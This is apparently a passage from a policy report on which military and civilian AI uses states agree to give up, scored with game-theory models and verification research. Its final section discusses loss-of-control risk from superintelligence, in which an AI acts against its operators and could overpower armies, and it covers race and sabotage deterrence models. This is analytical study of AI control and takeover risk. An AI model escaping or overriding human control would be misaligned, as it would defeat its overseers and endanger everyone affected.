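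Both readings may be right for now. The promise could become harder to keep if software could start an operation much faster than a human could approve it, because a government that expected to gain by acting first would have to give up that advantage. Liao said that China's armed forces had sought to use AI to speed up their decisions and act before their opponents.

The United States could accept the Shenzhen promise more easily than binding rules in Geneva, because the promise had no text for other states to interpret. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could write a text for it.

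### Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

At talks in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China discussed keeping powerful AI models from non-state actors. These include anyone who doesn't act for a government, but the usual worry is about terrorists and criminals. This is a different kind of restraint because it would deny a capability to others without requiring either country to give up a model or a military use of one.

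Strong states have good reasons to agree to keep some AI capabilities from criminals and terrorists. A better hacking tool for the United States may leave China worse off, and vice versa, but a criminal group with that tool can attack banks and hospitals in both countries. A terrorist group is also harder to deter than a government, because it may have no territory or industry to threaten in return. And a powerful state keeps more of its advantage if fewer others have the same capability.

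States have agreed before to keep weapons from non-state actors without giving up their own. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to stop non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all voted for it and kept their nuclear arsenals.

AI would be harder to control in this way. Making a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can count. A trained AI model is a computer file, so thieves can copy it without the owner noticing, and no government can be sure of recovering every copy.

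States could also give up more by making this promise than it seems. Almost all of an AI company's customers are literally non-state actors, so a rule would have to separate legitimate users from criminals. A government might make companies check who their customers are, but that wouldn't work for models that companies release for anyone to download, as China's DeepSeek has done. Banning such releases would remove one way for Chinese companies to win users abroad, and it would affect some American companies too.

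The two governments might also disagree about who counts as a non-state actor. Some hackers work for criminal gangs and for intelligence agencies at different times. A state that uses such people would lose their services by cutting them off, and might call them private citizens when they get caught. Bessent complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, which suggests the United States did not consider the problem solved.

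### What the EU has banned

The EU has gone furthest in turning promises into law. Its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, applies in all 27 member states. Since February 2025 it has banned eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that are likely to cause them significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to cause such harm
- social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personality and then treating them unfairly because of the rating
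- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer people's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
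- identifying people by their faces or other biometric data in public places in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The pledges on nuclear and military decisions have no comparable penalty.

The bans are weakest where governments want the technology. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but member governments obtained exceptions for the police. Officers may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or find a suspect in certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The ban on reading emotions applies to employers and schools but not to border guards, who can use such systems under less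 strict rules.

The EU AI Act does not cover military, defence or national-security uses, even when a private company carries them out. The Act bars a company from collecting millions of images of faces from social media to build a database for shops or the police, but the company could build the same database solely for an army's use. If the police then began using it, the Act would apply.

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the EU had limited power to regulate it. The defence exemption shows that member governments wanted to keep control of this area, but not that they plan to use all the banned practices there.

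The bans probably changed less than the long list suggests, because other laws and public criticism had already discouraged some of these practices. The American company Clearview AI built a facial-recognition database from billions of online pictures, and data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 under the EU's older privacy law. Microsoft announced in the same year, nearly two years before the EU adopted the Act, that it would withdraw tools that were supposed to infer emotions from faces.

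Hungary put the new EU ban to a harder test only a few weeks after it took effect. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament prohibited events such as Budapest's Pride march and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the EU ban, but the government considered this use of the technology worth the dispute.

From 2 December 2026 the EU also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That January, people had caused an outcry by using Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and of minors. xAI restricted the feature within weeks, long before the ban applied.

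Few governments would want to defend this use, and banning it leaves the rest of an image generator's value almost intact. A company that blocks the forbidden images can still sell the software to advertisers and film studios, though it has to pay for the safeguards, and they may sometimes reject a legitimate medical or artistic image.

### UNESCO and mass surveillance

The widest agreement on civilian AI covers mass surveillance, which many governments value highly. In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. They agreed that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The recommendation is not binding, and it doesn't define either term. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at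 the end of 2026.

China and Russia both adopted UNESCO's recommendation. China already had the world's largest network of surveillance cameras, which it did not dismantle, and its local governments had bought more facial-recognition AI after episodes of unrest. In 2022 Moscow's police used facial recognition in the metro to detain people they suspected of planning to protest against the war in Ukraine. Iran, another UNESCO member, announced in April 2023 that it would use cameras in public places to identify women who did not cover their hair.

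Social scoring is a less clear case. China's social credit system, the usual example, consists mainly of records and blacklists of people and companies that have broken rules or failed to pay debts. It does not give every citizen a score produced by AI. China could therefore support a ban on social scoring without changing its practices much.

The lack of a definition of mass surveillance also helps democracies. In 2023 France passed a law that let police test software that analyses video from public cameras at large events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software was meant to detect things like abandoned bags and sudden crowd movements, and the law banned it from using facial recognition. Civil liberties groups still called it mass surveillance, while the French government regarded it as a limited security measure.

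## Does value predict which AI uses states will give up?

UNESCO's members condemned mass surveillance in 2021, yet several of them went on using it. A test of whether value predicts which AI uses states will give up therefore has to look at what states do as well as what they sign. It also has to judge many capabilities by the same standards, because a few hand-picked examples could support almost any theory.

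### Ten capabilities

The table below rates ten capabilities as low, medium or high in four respects. Harm to the owner is the damage a capability could do to the state that has it, through accidents, theft or misuse. The cost of abstaining alone is how much worse off a state would be if its rival had the capability and it did not. The ratings are this report's own judgements and apply to a large military power such as the United States or China.

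| Capability | Military value | Economic value | Harm to its owner | Cost of abstaining alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deciding on nuclear launch | Low: leaders can already order a launch | Low: no commercial use | High: a false alarm could start a nuclear war | Low: submarines can still retaliate |
| Weapons that nobody can recall and that attack any target | Low: commanders can't plan around them | Low: no commercial use | High: they may attack their own side | Low: controllable weapons do the job better |
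| Help for non-state makers of biological weapons | Low: it arms people the state doesn't control | Low: few honest customers need it | High: diseases cross borders | Low: a rival gains little by helping terrorists |
| Tools for making sexual-abuse imagery | Low: no military use | Low: image generators sell without it | Medium: it hurts citizens and angers voters | Low: a rival gains no power from it |
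| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Low: the targets are mostly the state's own people | Low: a small part of the AI market | Medium: data can leak and citizens may resent it | Low: a rival's cameras watch its own people |
| Influence operations | Low: little sign so far of larger audiences | Low: hardly any lawful market | Low: exposure is mainly embarrassing | Low: a state can reply openly |
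| Targeting support | High: a small staff can find many targets | Medium: similar software serves businesses | Medium: it can mark the wrong targets | High: a rival could strike faster |
| Drones that pick their own targets | High: they can attack despite jamming | Low: civilian drones don't need this | Medium: they may hit friendly troops | High: jamming would stop only one side's drones |
| Offensive cyber agents | High: skilled hackers are scarce | Medium: they share skills with programming tools | Medium: thieves could turn them on their owner | High: a rival could find flaws first |
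| General-purpose frontier models | High: they support many other military uses | High: revenue is large and growing | Medium: accidents and misuse at home | High: the economy and army could both fall behind |

Four rules turn these ratings into payoff patterns:

- A capability is in the no-conflict pattern if abstaining alone costs little and neither kind of value exceeds the harm. States should give it up readily.
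- It is in a stag hunt if abstaining alone is costly but neither kind of value exceeds the harm. States should give it up if they can see their rivals doing the same.
- It is in a prisoner's dilemma if either kind of value exceeds the harm and economic value is not high. States should keep it unless a ban comes with inspections and penalties.
- It is in deadlock if either kind of value exceeds the harm and economic value is high. States should refuse a ban altogether.

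Economic value separates the last two patterns because two countries can both grow richer from the same technology, while military gains tend to cancel out when both sides have a weapon.

### Hits and misses

| Capability | Pattern | Prediction | What states had done by late November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deciding on nuclear launch | No conflict | Give up | The United States, China and others promised human control | Hit |
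| Weapons that nobody can recall and that attack any target | No conflict | Give up | The Geneva talks produced no ban | Miss |
| Help for non-state makers of biological weapons | No conflict | Give up | The United States and China discussed the wider problem but announced no joint rule | Undecided |
| Tools for making sexual-abuse imagery | No conflict | Give up | The EU adopted a ban that applies from 2 December | Hit |
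| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No conflict | Give up | UNESCO's members condemned them, but many kept mass surveillance | Miss |
| Influence operations | No conflict | Give up | States continued them and agreed no ban | Miss |
| Targeting support | Prisoner's dilemma | Keep | Armies expanded it | Hit |
| Drones that pick their own targets | Prisoner's dilemma | Keep | Major powers resisted binding rules | Hit |
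| Offensive cyber agents | Prisoner's dilemma | Keep | States began using them | Hit |
| General-purpose frontier models | Deadlock | Keep | Governments competed to build them | Hit |

The ranking is right about six capabilities and wrong about three, with one undecided. That is worse than simply predicting that states would never give up anything, which would have been right in seven of the nine decided cases.

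But that forecast did not identify which capabilities states would give up, and the ranking helps a little with this. States kept all four capabilities with high military value. Of the five decided cases with low value, they gave up two. Low value may therefore be necessary for a ban, but it is not enough. The evidence that it is necessary is weak, because if states had chosen two of the nine capabilities at random to give up, both would have had low value in 10 of the 36 possible pairs, or about 28 per cent of the time.

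The ratings also came after the outcomes, so hindsight may have shaped them. For example, raising the military value of influence operations from low to medium would classify them as a prisoner's dilemma and make a wrong prediction correct. A critic could also lower the score by not counting the EU's ban on sexual-abuse imagery, since the EU has only 27 members.

Comparing two issues between the same two countries depends less on the ratings. When Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear launches in November 2024, their governments' talks on nuclear arms had stalled, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Pentagon expected China to grow its arsenal from about 500 operational warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030. The two countries could agree to forgo a use of AI that neither seemed to want, but not to limit the warheads that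 both valued.

The wrong prediction about surveillance is the easiest to explain. Many governments buy surveillance technology mainly to control their own populations, and the table has no column for that kind of value. Adding one would probably correct the prediction, but adding a new kind of value after every wrong prediction would make an explanation based on value impossible to disprove.

Resistance to banning weapons that nobody can recall is more puzzling, because no army has an obvious reason to want them. Governments may reject even a harmless ban because they fear what might follow it. The expert group's September 2026 report included restrictions on systems that can't comply with international law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to human control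 created no new legal standards and that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript.

Influence operations are cheap and easy to deny. A state may keep a tool of little value if it costs almost nothing and no rival could prove that the state had broken a promise to give it up.

### When inspection gives too much away

Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle settle their dispute on the same terms without paying for it, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could let in enough inspectors to make cheating visible. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

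In their model, one state might arm secretly, and its rival offers concessions if it refrains. The state that might arm can stay closed, so that its rival has to rely on spies and satellites, or it can accept inspections. A deal without inspections deters cheating if

*d*[*s* + *q*(1 − *s*)]*V* ≥ *dsG* − *k*

Here *d* is the weight a state gives to the next period, *s* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and *q* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *V* is what the two states together save by keeping the deal. *G* is how much more the cheat would get with the weapon than after being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

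As an invented example, suppose the dispute is over something worth 10. War now would give the monitoring state 4 and its rival 3, and would destroy the remaining 3, so *V* is 3. With the new weapon the rival would get 8 instead of 3, so *G* is 5. If *d* is 0.9, *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.1, the condition holds when *q* is at least 0.59. Spies who would catch only 30 per cent of secret efforts would not meet that threshold, so the deal needs inspectors.

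But what the inspectors learn may help their own country win a war. With the same numbers, Coe and Vaynman's conditions hold only if inspections raise the monitoring state's payoff from war from 4 to no more than about 4.6. Above that, the monitoring state would be tempted to exploit what it had learned, and the other state would do better to shut the inspectors out, so the deal fails.

In the model, if inspectors could check compliance without learning anything else, the two states could always make a deal, however valuable the weapon. This counts against the value explanation, but value still matters when inspections do reveal secrets, because a more tempting weapon requires closer monitoring. If the weapon in the example gave a cheating state 8.5 instead of 8, the required chance of detection would rise from 59 to 76 per cent.

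This argument works better for weapons than for general-purpose models. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a cost that both states would like to avoid. A frontier model also earns money and raises output, so two governments might want to keep their models even if each could verify perfectly that the other had given up its own.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers did manage to limit large warships,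 which their spies could count without inspections.

The Iraqi case shows that a state with nothing to hide may still have good reason to refuse inspections. Complete openness might not have prevented the war, though, since the United States also wanted to remove Saddam's government.

A rule requiring drones to wait for a pilot's approval would pose the same difficulty, because an inspector would probably have to examine the targeting software.

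Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that inspection matters only if both governments want a deal. Trump gave little sign of wanting one after meeting Xi in September 2026. He said that when "you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He may have feared revealing secrets or simply wanted to keep the lead.

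### Technologies that look alike

Limits on some weapons are much easier to verify than limits on others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes much of the difference to two features of a technology: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability), and how widely armed forces and the economy use it (integration). Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike, and a close inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

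They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and split some of them into periods because their features changed. This gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements fairly easily. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements but avoided or restricted inspections. |
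| Military and civilian versions look alike | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements succeeded with intrusive inspections or narrow rules. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and satellites. States reached almost no agreements. |

Long-range rockets show why the differences matter. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American analysts could find Soviet launch sites but could not easily tell missiles from space rockets, because both used the same boosters and facilities. The United States asked for inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. Both countries could then distinguish missiles from space rockets at a distance, and they agreed on limits without inspections.

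Satellites changed in the opposite direction. Early satellites had a few recognisable purposes, but later spacecraft could dock with another satellite to repair or sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, while the United States feared inspections would expose its military satellites.

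Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of similar appearance and many uses a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect military AI to fall into it. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, adds in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that hacking software may sit on both military and civilian networks, so outsiders can't easily tell what it is for. He also says that even when a drone is obviously military, outsiders can't see whether it uses AI.

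This explanation covers some failures that value alone does not. For example, the superpowers kept returning to talks on anti-satellite weapons, which suggests they saw some benefit in a ban. It also better accounts for the wrong prediction about influence operations, since a fake profile run by a spy looks much like one run by a private citizen.

But the difficulty of inspection can't replace value as an explanation. Nuclear command software is highly secret and hard for outsiders to inspect, yet the United States and China promised to keep launches under human control. They didn't need inspectors because neither had much reason to cheat. Coe and Vaynman leave such cases out of their model because, they argue, a state that doesn't want to arm needs no deal.

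Biological weapons are another exception. The technology was in the dead zone when states agreed to ban the weapons in 1972, and the convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme. States can therefore agree to a ban they cannot verify, but a government that still wants the weapon may break it.

Drones and cyber agents are both valuable and hard to inspect, so the lack of a ban on either can't show which obstacle matters more. Vaynman and Volpe also knew the outcomes when they rated their cases, as was true of the ranking of AI capabilities. The two studies of inspection are not fully independent, because Jane Vaynman worked on both.

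Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities in the dead zone. They could forbid attacks on hospitals' computer systems, for example, without trying to count hacking tools. But a state could then respond only after the damage is done. A rule about who or what a weapon may attack would also be easier to enforce than a rule about who must approve the attack. Investigators may be able to see that a drone hit a civilian building, but public evidence often doesn't show how far a person was involved in a strike, as Anews notes.

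### Different states and changing values

The ratings treat all major powers alike, but their governments disagree about the same weapons. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one in November 2026, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian. Russia led the opposition. Ukraine and Russia are fighting the same drone war, so the weapons' usefulness at the front can't fully explain why their positions differ. Ukraine's need for European support and China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons may matter as much.

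The article also says that European and NATO members were open to a protocol, but it lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The inconsistency may reflect support for a compromise. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

The CCW works by consensus, so the average rating across its parties would be a poor predictor of the outcome. For a domestic law or an agreement between two countries, the governments concerned matter more.

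Economic value can also limit a government's willingness to regulate. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". This fits the ranking's high economic value for frontier models. His statement is weaker evidence than a change in spending, since politicians often exaggerate what they would lose by accepting a limit.

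A change in one rating can move a capability into a different pattern. If warning times became so short that a human could not order a nuclear response before an attack destroyed the means to launch it, states would lose more by abstaining alone and would find it harder to keep a promise of human control. By contrast, if governments rated the harm from general-purpose models to the models' owners as high instead of medium, these models would move from deadlock to a stag hunt under the rules above. Governments would then have a reason to give them up together, provided each could see that the others were doing so.

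### Other ways to choose priorities

The ranking estimates which limits states would find easy to accept, but other limits might prevent more harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, looks for the most important limits instead. She wrote her proposal as a contribution to a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

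Sisson wants the two countries to rank the possible triggers of an AI-related military crisis. Some triggers are technical, such as an undetected error in a model or a distorted signal. Others come from a government's use of a system, including accidental or unauthorised use. She offers three ways to rank them:

- by risk, which is the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness
- by the number of foreseeable situations in which a type of system could cause a crisis
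- by maturity, meaning how soon the technology will be ready for military use

Sisson acknowledges that each has a weakness. Nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities, no list of situations can be complete, and predictions about maturity soon become outdated. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, favours dealing with mature systems first while watching for newer ones that develop unexpectedly fast.

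These methods would change the order of negotiations. Ranking uses by maturity would put targeting support and drones near the top, because armies already use them, but if the value ranking is right, states will resist limits on both. Ranking by seriousness alone would put nuclear launch first, and a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions is also one of the easiest to obtain. A negotiator could combine seriousness and value by looking for dangerous uses that neither side values much.

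Kahl's proposals come close to this. He suggests that American and Chinese forces require human approval for any use of weapons during peacetime encounters, such as when one side's aircraft intercept the other's. This would cover the small incidents that a promise about "major" operations leaves out. Neither side would lose much, because they rarely want to fire in such encounters. He also proposes that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That would probably be harder to obtain, because a government that hoped to disrupt an enemy's launch during a war would have to give up a valuable option.

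### Predictions that could prove the ranking wrong

The ranking predicts that the United States and China will publish a joint commitment by 31 December 2027 to keep non-state actors from getting AI help with biological weapons. Neither would give up anything it values, and Kahl thinks they share an interest in preventing biological attacks by such actors. If they sign other agreements on AI by then but not this one, the low-value half of the ranking will look even weaker. If a crisis, over Taiwan for instance, ends their talks, the missing agreement will be less useful as evidence about value.

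If the two governments adopt a written version of the Shenzhen understanding by the same date, the prediction is that it will restrict targeting support very little. It might require a human to order a major operation. An agreement that both required a human to examine each target and let the other country check would contradict the prediction, because it would show that the two governments were willing to give up something of high military value.

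The clearest test will come in 2028, when the CCW's expert group is due to finish its work on autonomous weapons. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the group would clarify which weapons the law of war prohibits and which ones states could regulate, according to Yeni Şafak. The ranking predicts that any binding prohibitions the CCW adopts by the end of that year will cover only weapons that nobody can control or that could not be used lawfully anyway.

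The drafting so far suggests the same. The experts' working definition, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, so it seems to exclude a drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen. Human Rights Watch reports that the September 2026 text also lost its references to design, development, predictability and reliability after the United States, Russia and others demanded changes.

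ICRC (2026) again proposes a much more demanding ban, on weapons that target people. If the United States and Russia both accept it in a binding protocol by the end of 2028, the ranking will have been wrong about one of the capabilities it rates most highly. It will have been wrong in the opposite direction if states can't agree by then to ban even weapons that attack any target and can't be recalled.

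## Could uncontrollable AI become a weapon nobody wants?

The ranking of capabilities placed general-purpose frontier models in deadlock, but they would move to a stag hunt if governments came to see them as a grave danger to their own makers. The most serious danger of this kind is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. The argument is mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes superintelligence as still only a theoretical possibility.

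### How a race could defeat its own purpose

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to build it before China did. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind this argument to see where they lead. One is that the first state with superintelligence could defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a state that tried to win the race would face three dangers in turn.

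The first is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the leading state's data centres and chip factories before that state finished its superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side could spare time for safety. The leading state would also lose its lead if spies could steal its work, but the rival would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

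The second danger is loss of control. The system would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for anyone else to catch up, which would leave little time to develop and test controls. A system able to overpower every foreign army could also overpower its owner's. Katzke and Futerman claim that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should also expect a higher risk of losing control, and greater harm if it happens, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

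The third danger is that the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence could overpower everyone else in their own country. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

This reasoning works best against people who already believe in a decisive advantage. A government that expects AI to bring gradual gains can keep building without contradicting itself. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. That may be hard in practice, because companies improve their commercial models step by step and it is not obvious which step a government should forbid.

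An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows why competitors would take risks. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 per cent. Halving the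 enmity between two teams leads both to choose complete safety.

More information can increase the danger. If the two hostile teams know exactly how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, which is usually small. This doesn't count against inspections, because an inspector who confirms that nobody is racing gives states different information from a spy who reports how close a race has become. The model explains why racers cut corners, but it can't show whether they would rather stop, because its teams have no option to decline the race.

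Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the danger seriously but don't expect a voluntary pause to work. They argue that armed forces want the same hazardous capabilities that would prompt a pause, and that without a way to check compliance, each side would fear the other's secret work. Officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid losing to a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

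Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to be a rival's bid for dominance. It might secretly disrupt the training of a model or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep the threats from causing a war, they want states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and say in advance how they would escalate.

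Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have doubts about this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), because they expect sabotage to slow AI development rather than stop it for good, and they warn that it could lead to war. If companies made their projects very hard to hack, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving very fast.

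### How much risk is too much?

An example with invented numbers shows when a state would want not to build such an AI. Suppose a controlled victory is worth +10 to a state, a rival's controlled victory is worth −10, and loss of control by either side is worth −90 to both. If neither builds, each gets 0. Let *p* be the chance of losing control if one side builds and *q* the chance if both build. If both build and neither loses control, each is equally likely to win.

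A state that builds alone can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, or 10 − 100*p*. If only its rival builds, it can expect −10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, or −10 − 80*p*. If both build, victory and defeat cancel out on average when they keep control, so each can expect −90*q*.

| Chance of losing control | Neither builds | Only this state builds | Only the rival builds | Both build | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
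| *p* = 5%, *q* = 8% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −7.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *p* = 20%, *q* = 25% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −22.5 | Stag hunt |
| *p* = 20%, *q* = 30% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −27 | No conflict |

In the first row, a state does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the rival abstains, and −7.2 instead of −14 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build, although both would be better off if neither did.

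In the second row, a state does better to abstain if its rival abstains, because building alone would bring −10. If the rival builds, joining the race (−22.5) is slightly better than staying out (−26). In the third row, a second project adds so much danger that staying out is better even if the rival builds.

Victory and defeat are worth the same in every row, so the risk alone determines whether both states pursue the capability or neither wants it. Each government's decision depends on its own estimate of that risk. In this example, a state expects to gain by building alone only if it thinks *p* is below 10 per cent, and experts disagree about whether it is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite survey data in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The researchers were not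 estimating the risk of one government's project, but their answers suggest that two well-informed governments could disagree.

Such a disagreement could start a race. Suppose one government believes the figures in the first row and its rival believes those in the second. The first builds whatever its rival does. Seeing this, the second builds too, because it prefers −22.5 to −26, even though it thinks the race has a one-in-four chance of ending in disaster. Convincing only the more cautious government of the danger would therefore not prevent the race.

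Sabotage can also change the pattern. In the first row, a state expects to gain 5 by building alone. If its rival would wreck the project more than half the time, and the state would lose 5 when that happened, it would do better to abstain as long as its rival also abstained.

Katzke and Futerman think that states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that checks on compliance need not be close to perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. The second row supports their argument, since in that case a state should abstain if it thinks its rival is at least 26 per cent likely to abstain too.

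But that result depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. If a state thought it as bad as losing control, rating both at −90, it would need 79 per cent confidence at the same levels of risk. It would also never abstain while its rival built, however dangerous the race, because no outcome would be worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman come close to this view of defeat. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its superintelligence would escape control and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It counts Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. With these figures, it would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. Adding the risks of war and of a coup would lower that threshold, but the fear of a decisive defeat still makes imperfect checks harder to accept.

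Roussel and colleagues offer a more detailed model, in which one state may be ahead and each chooses whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They find four possible situations: both states pause, both race, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, or the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it.

The formulas divide the harm from a catastrophe by the value of a safe victory. When evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race that depends mostly on capability, both race if this ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, a pause requires them to trust each other, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If losing the race were less harmful, so that the winner's advantage fell by 30 per cent, the thresholds would drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A promise to share the benefits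 of AI could therefore make a pause easier to reach, if the loser believed it.

The moratorium in the model is weaker than the word suggests. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, and the chance of catastrophe falls to zero. The formulas therefore show when two states would agree to develop superintelligence carefully, assuming that enough care makes it safe, but not whether either would give it up. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, though according to the paper, a president facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term interest. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

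### The case for racing anyway

Aschenbrenner thought the risk of losing control was a reason for the United States to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment and use some of that lead to work on safety. This is a reasonable plan if the lead is large and the leader knows it. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan also requires that China not attack in the meantime and that the American government be willing to give up part of its lead. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

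The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would give a state as large an advantage as both sides in this debate assume. He argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, superintelligence may not give any state a decisive advantage, and governments have less reason to race for it or to attack a rival that is racing. Loss of control could still be a danger, because an AI might do great harm without being able to disarm a nuclear power. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

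Dodge and Hochberg object that China would cheat. They argue that China favours international rules because it is behind in some areas, and because American courts would enforce the rules while the Chinese Communist Party ignored them. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They recommend that the United States deny China advanced technology and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

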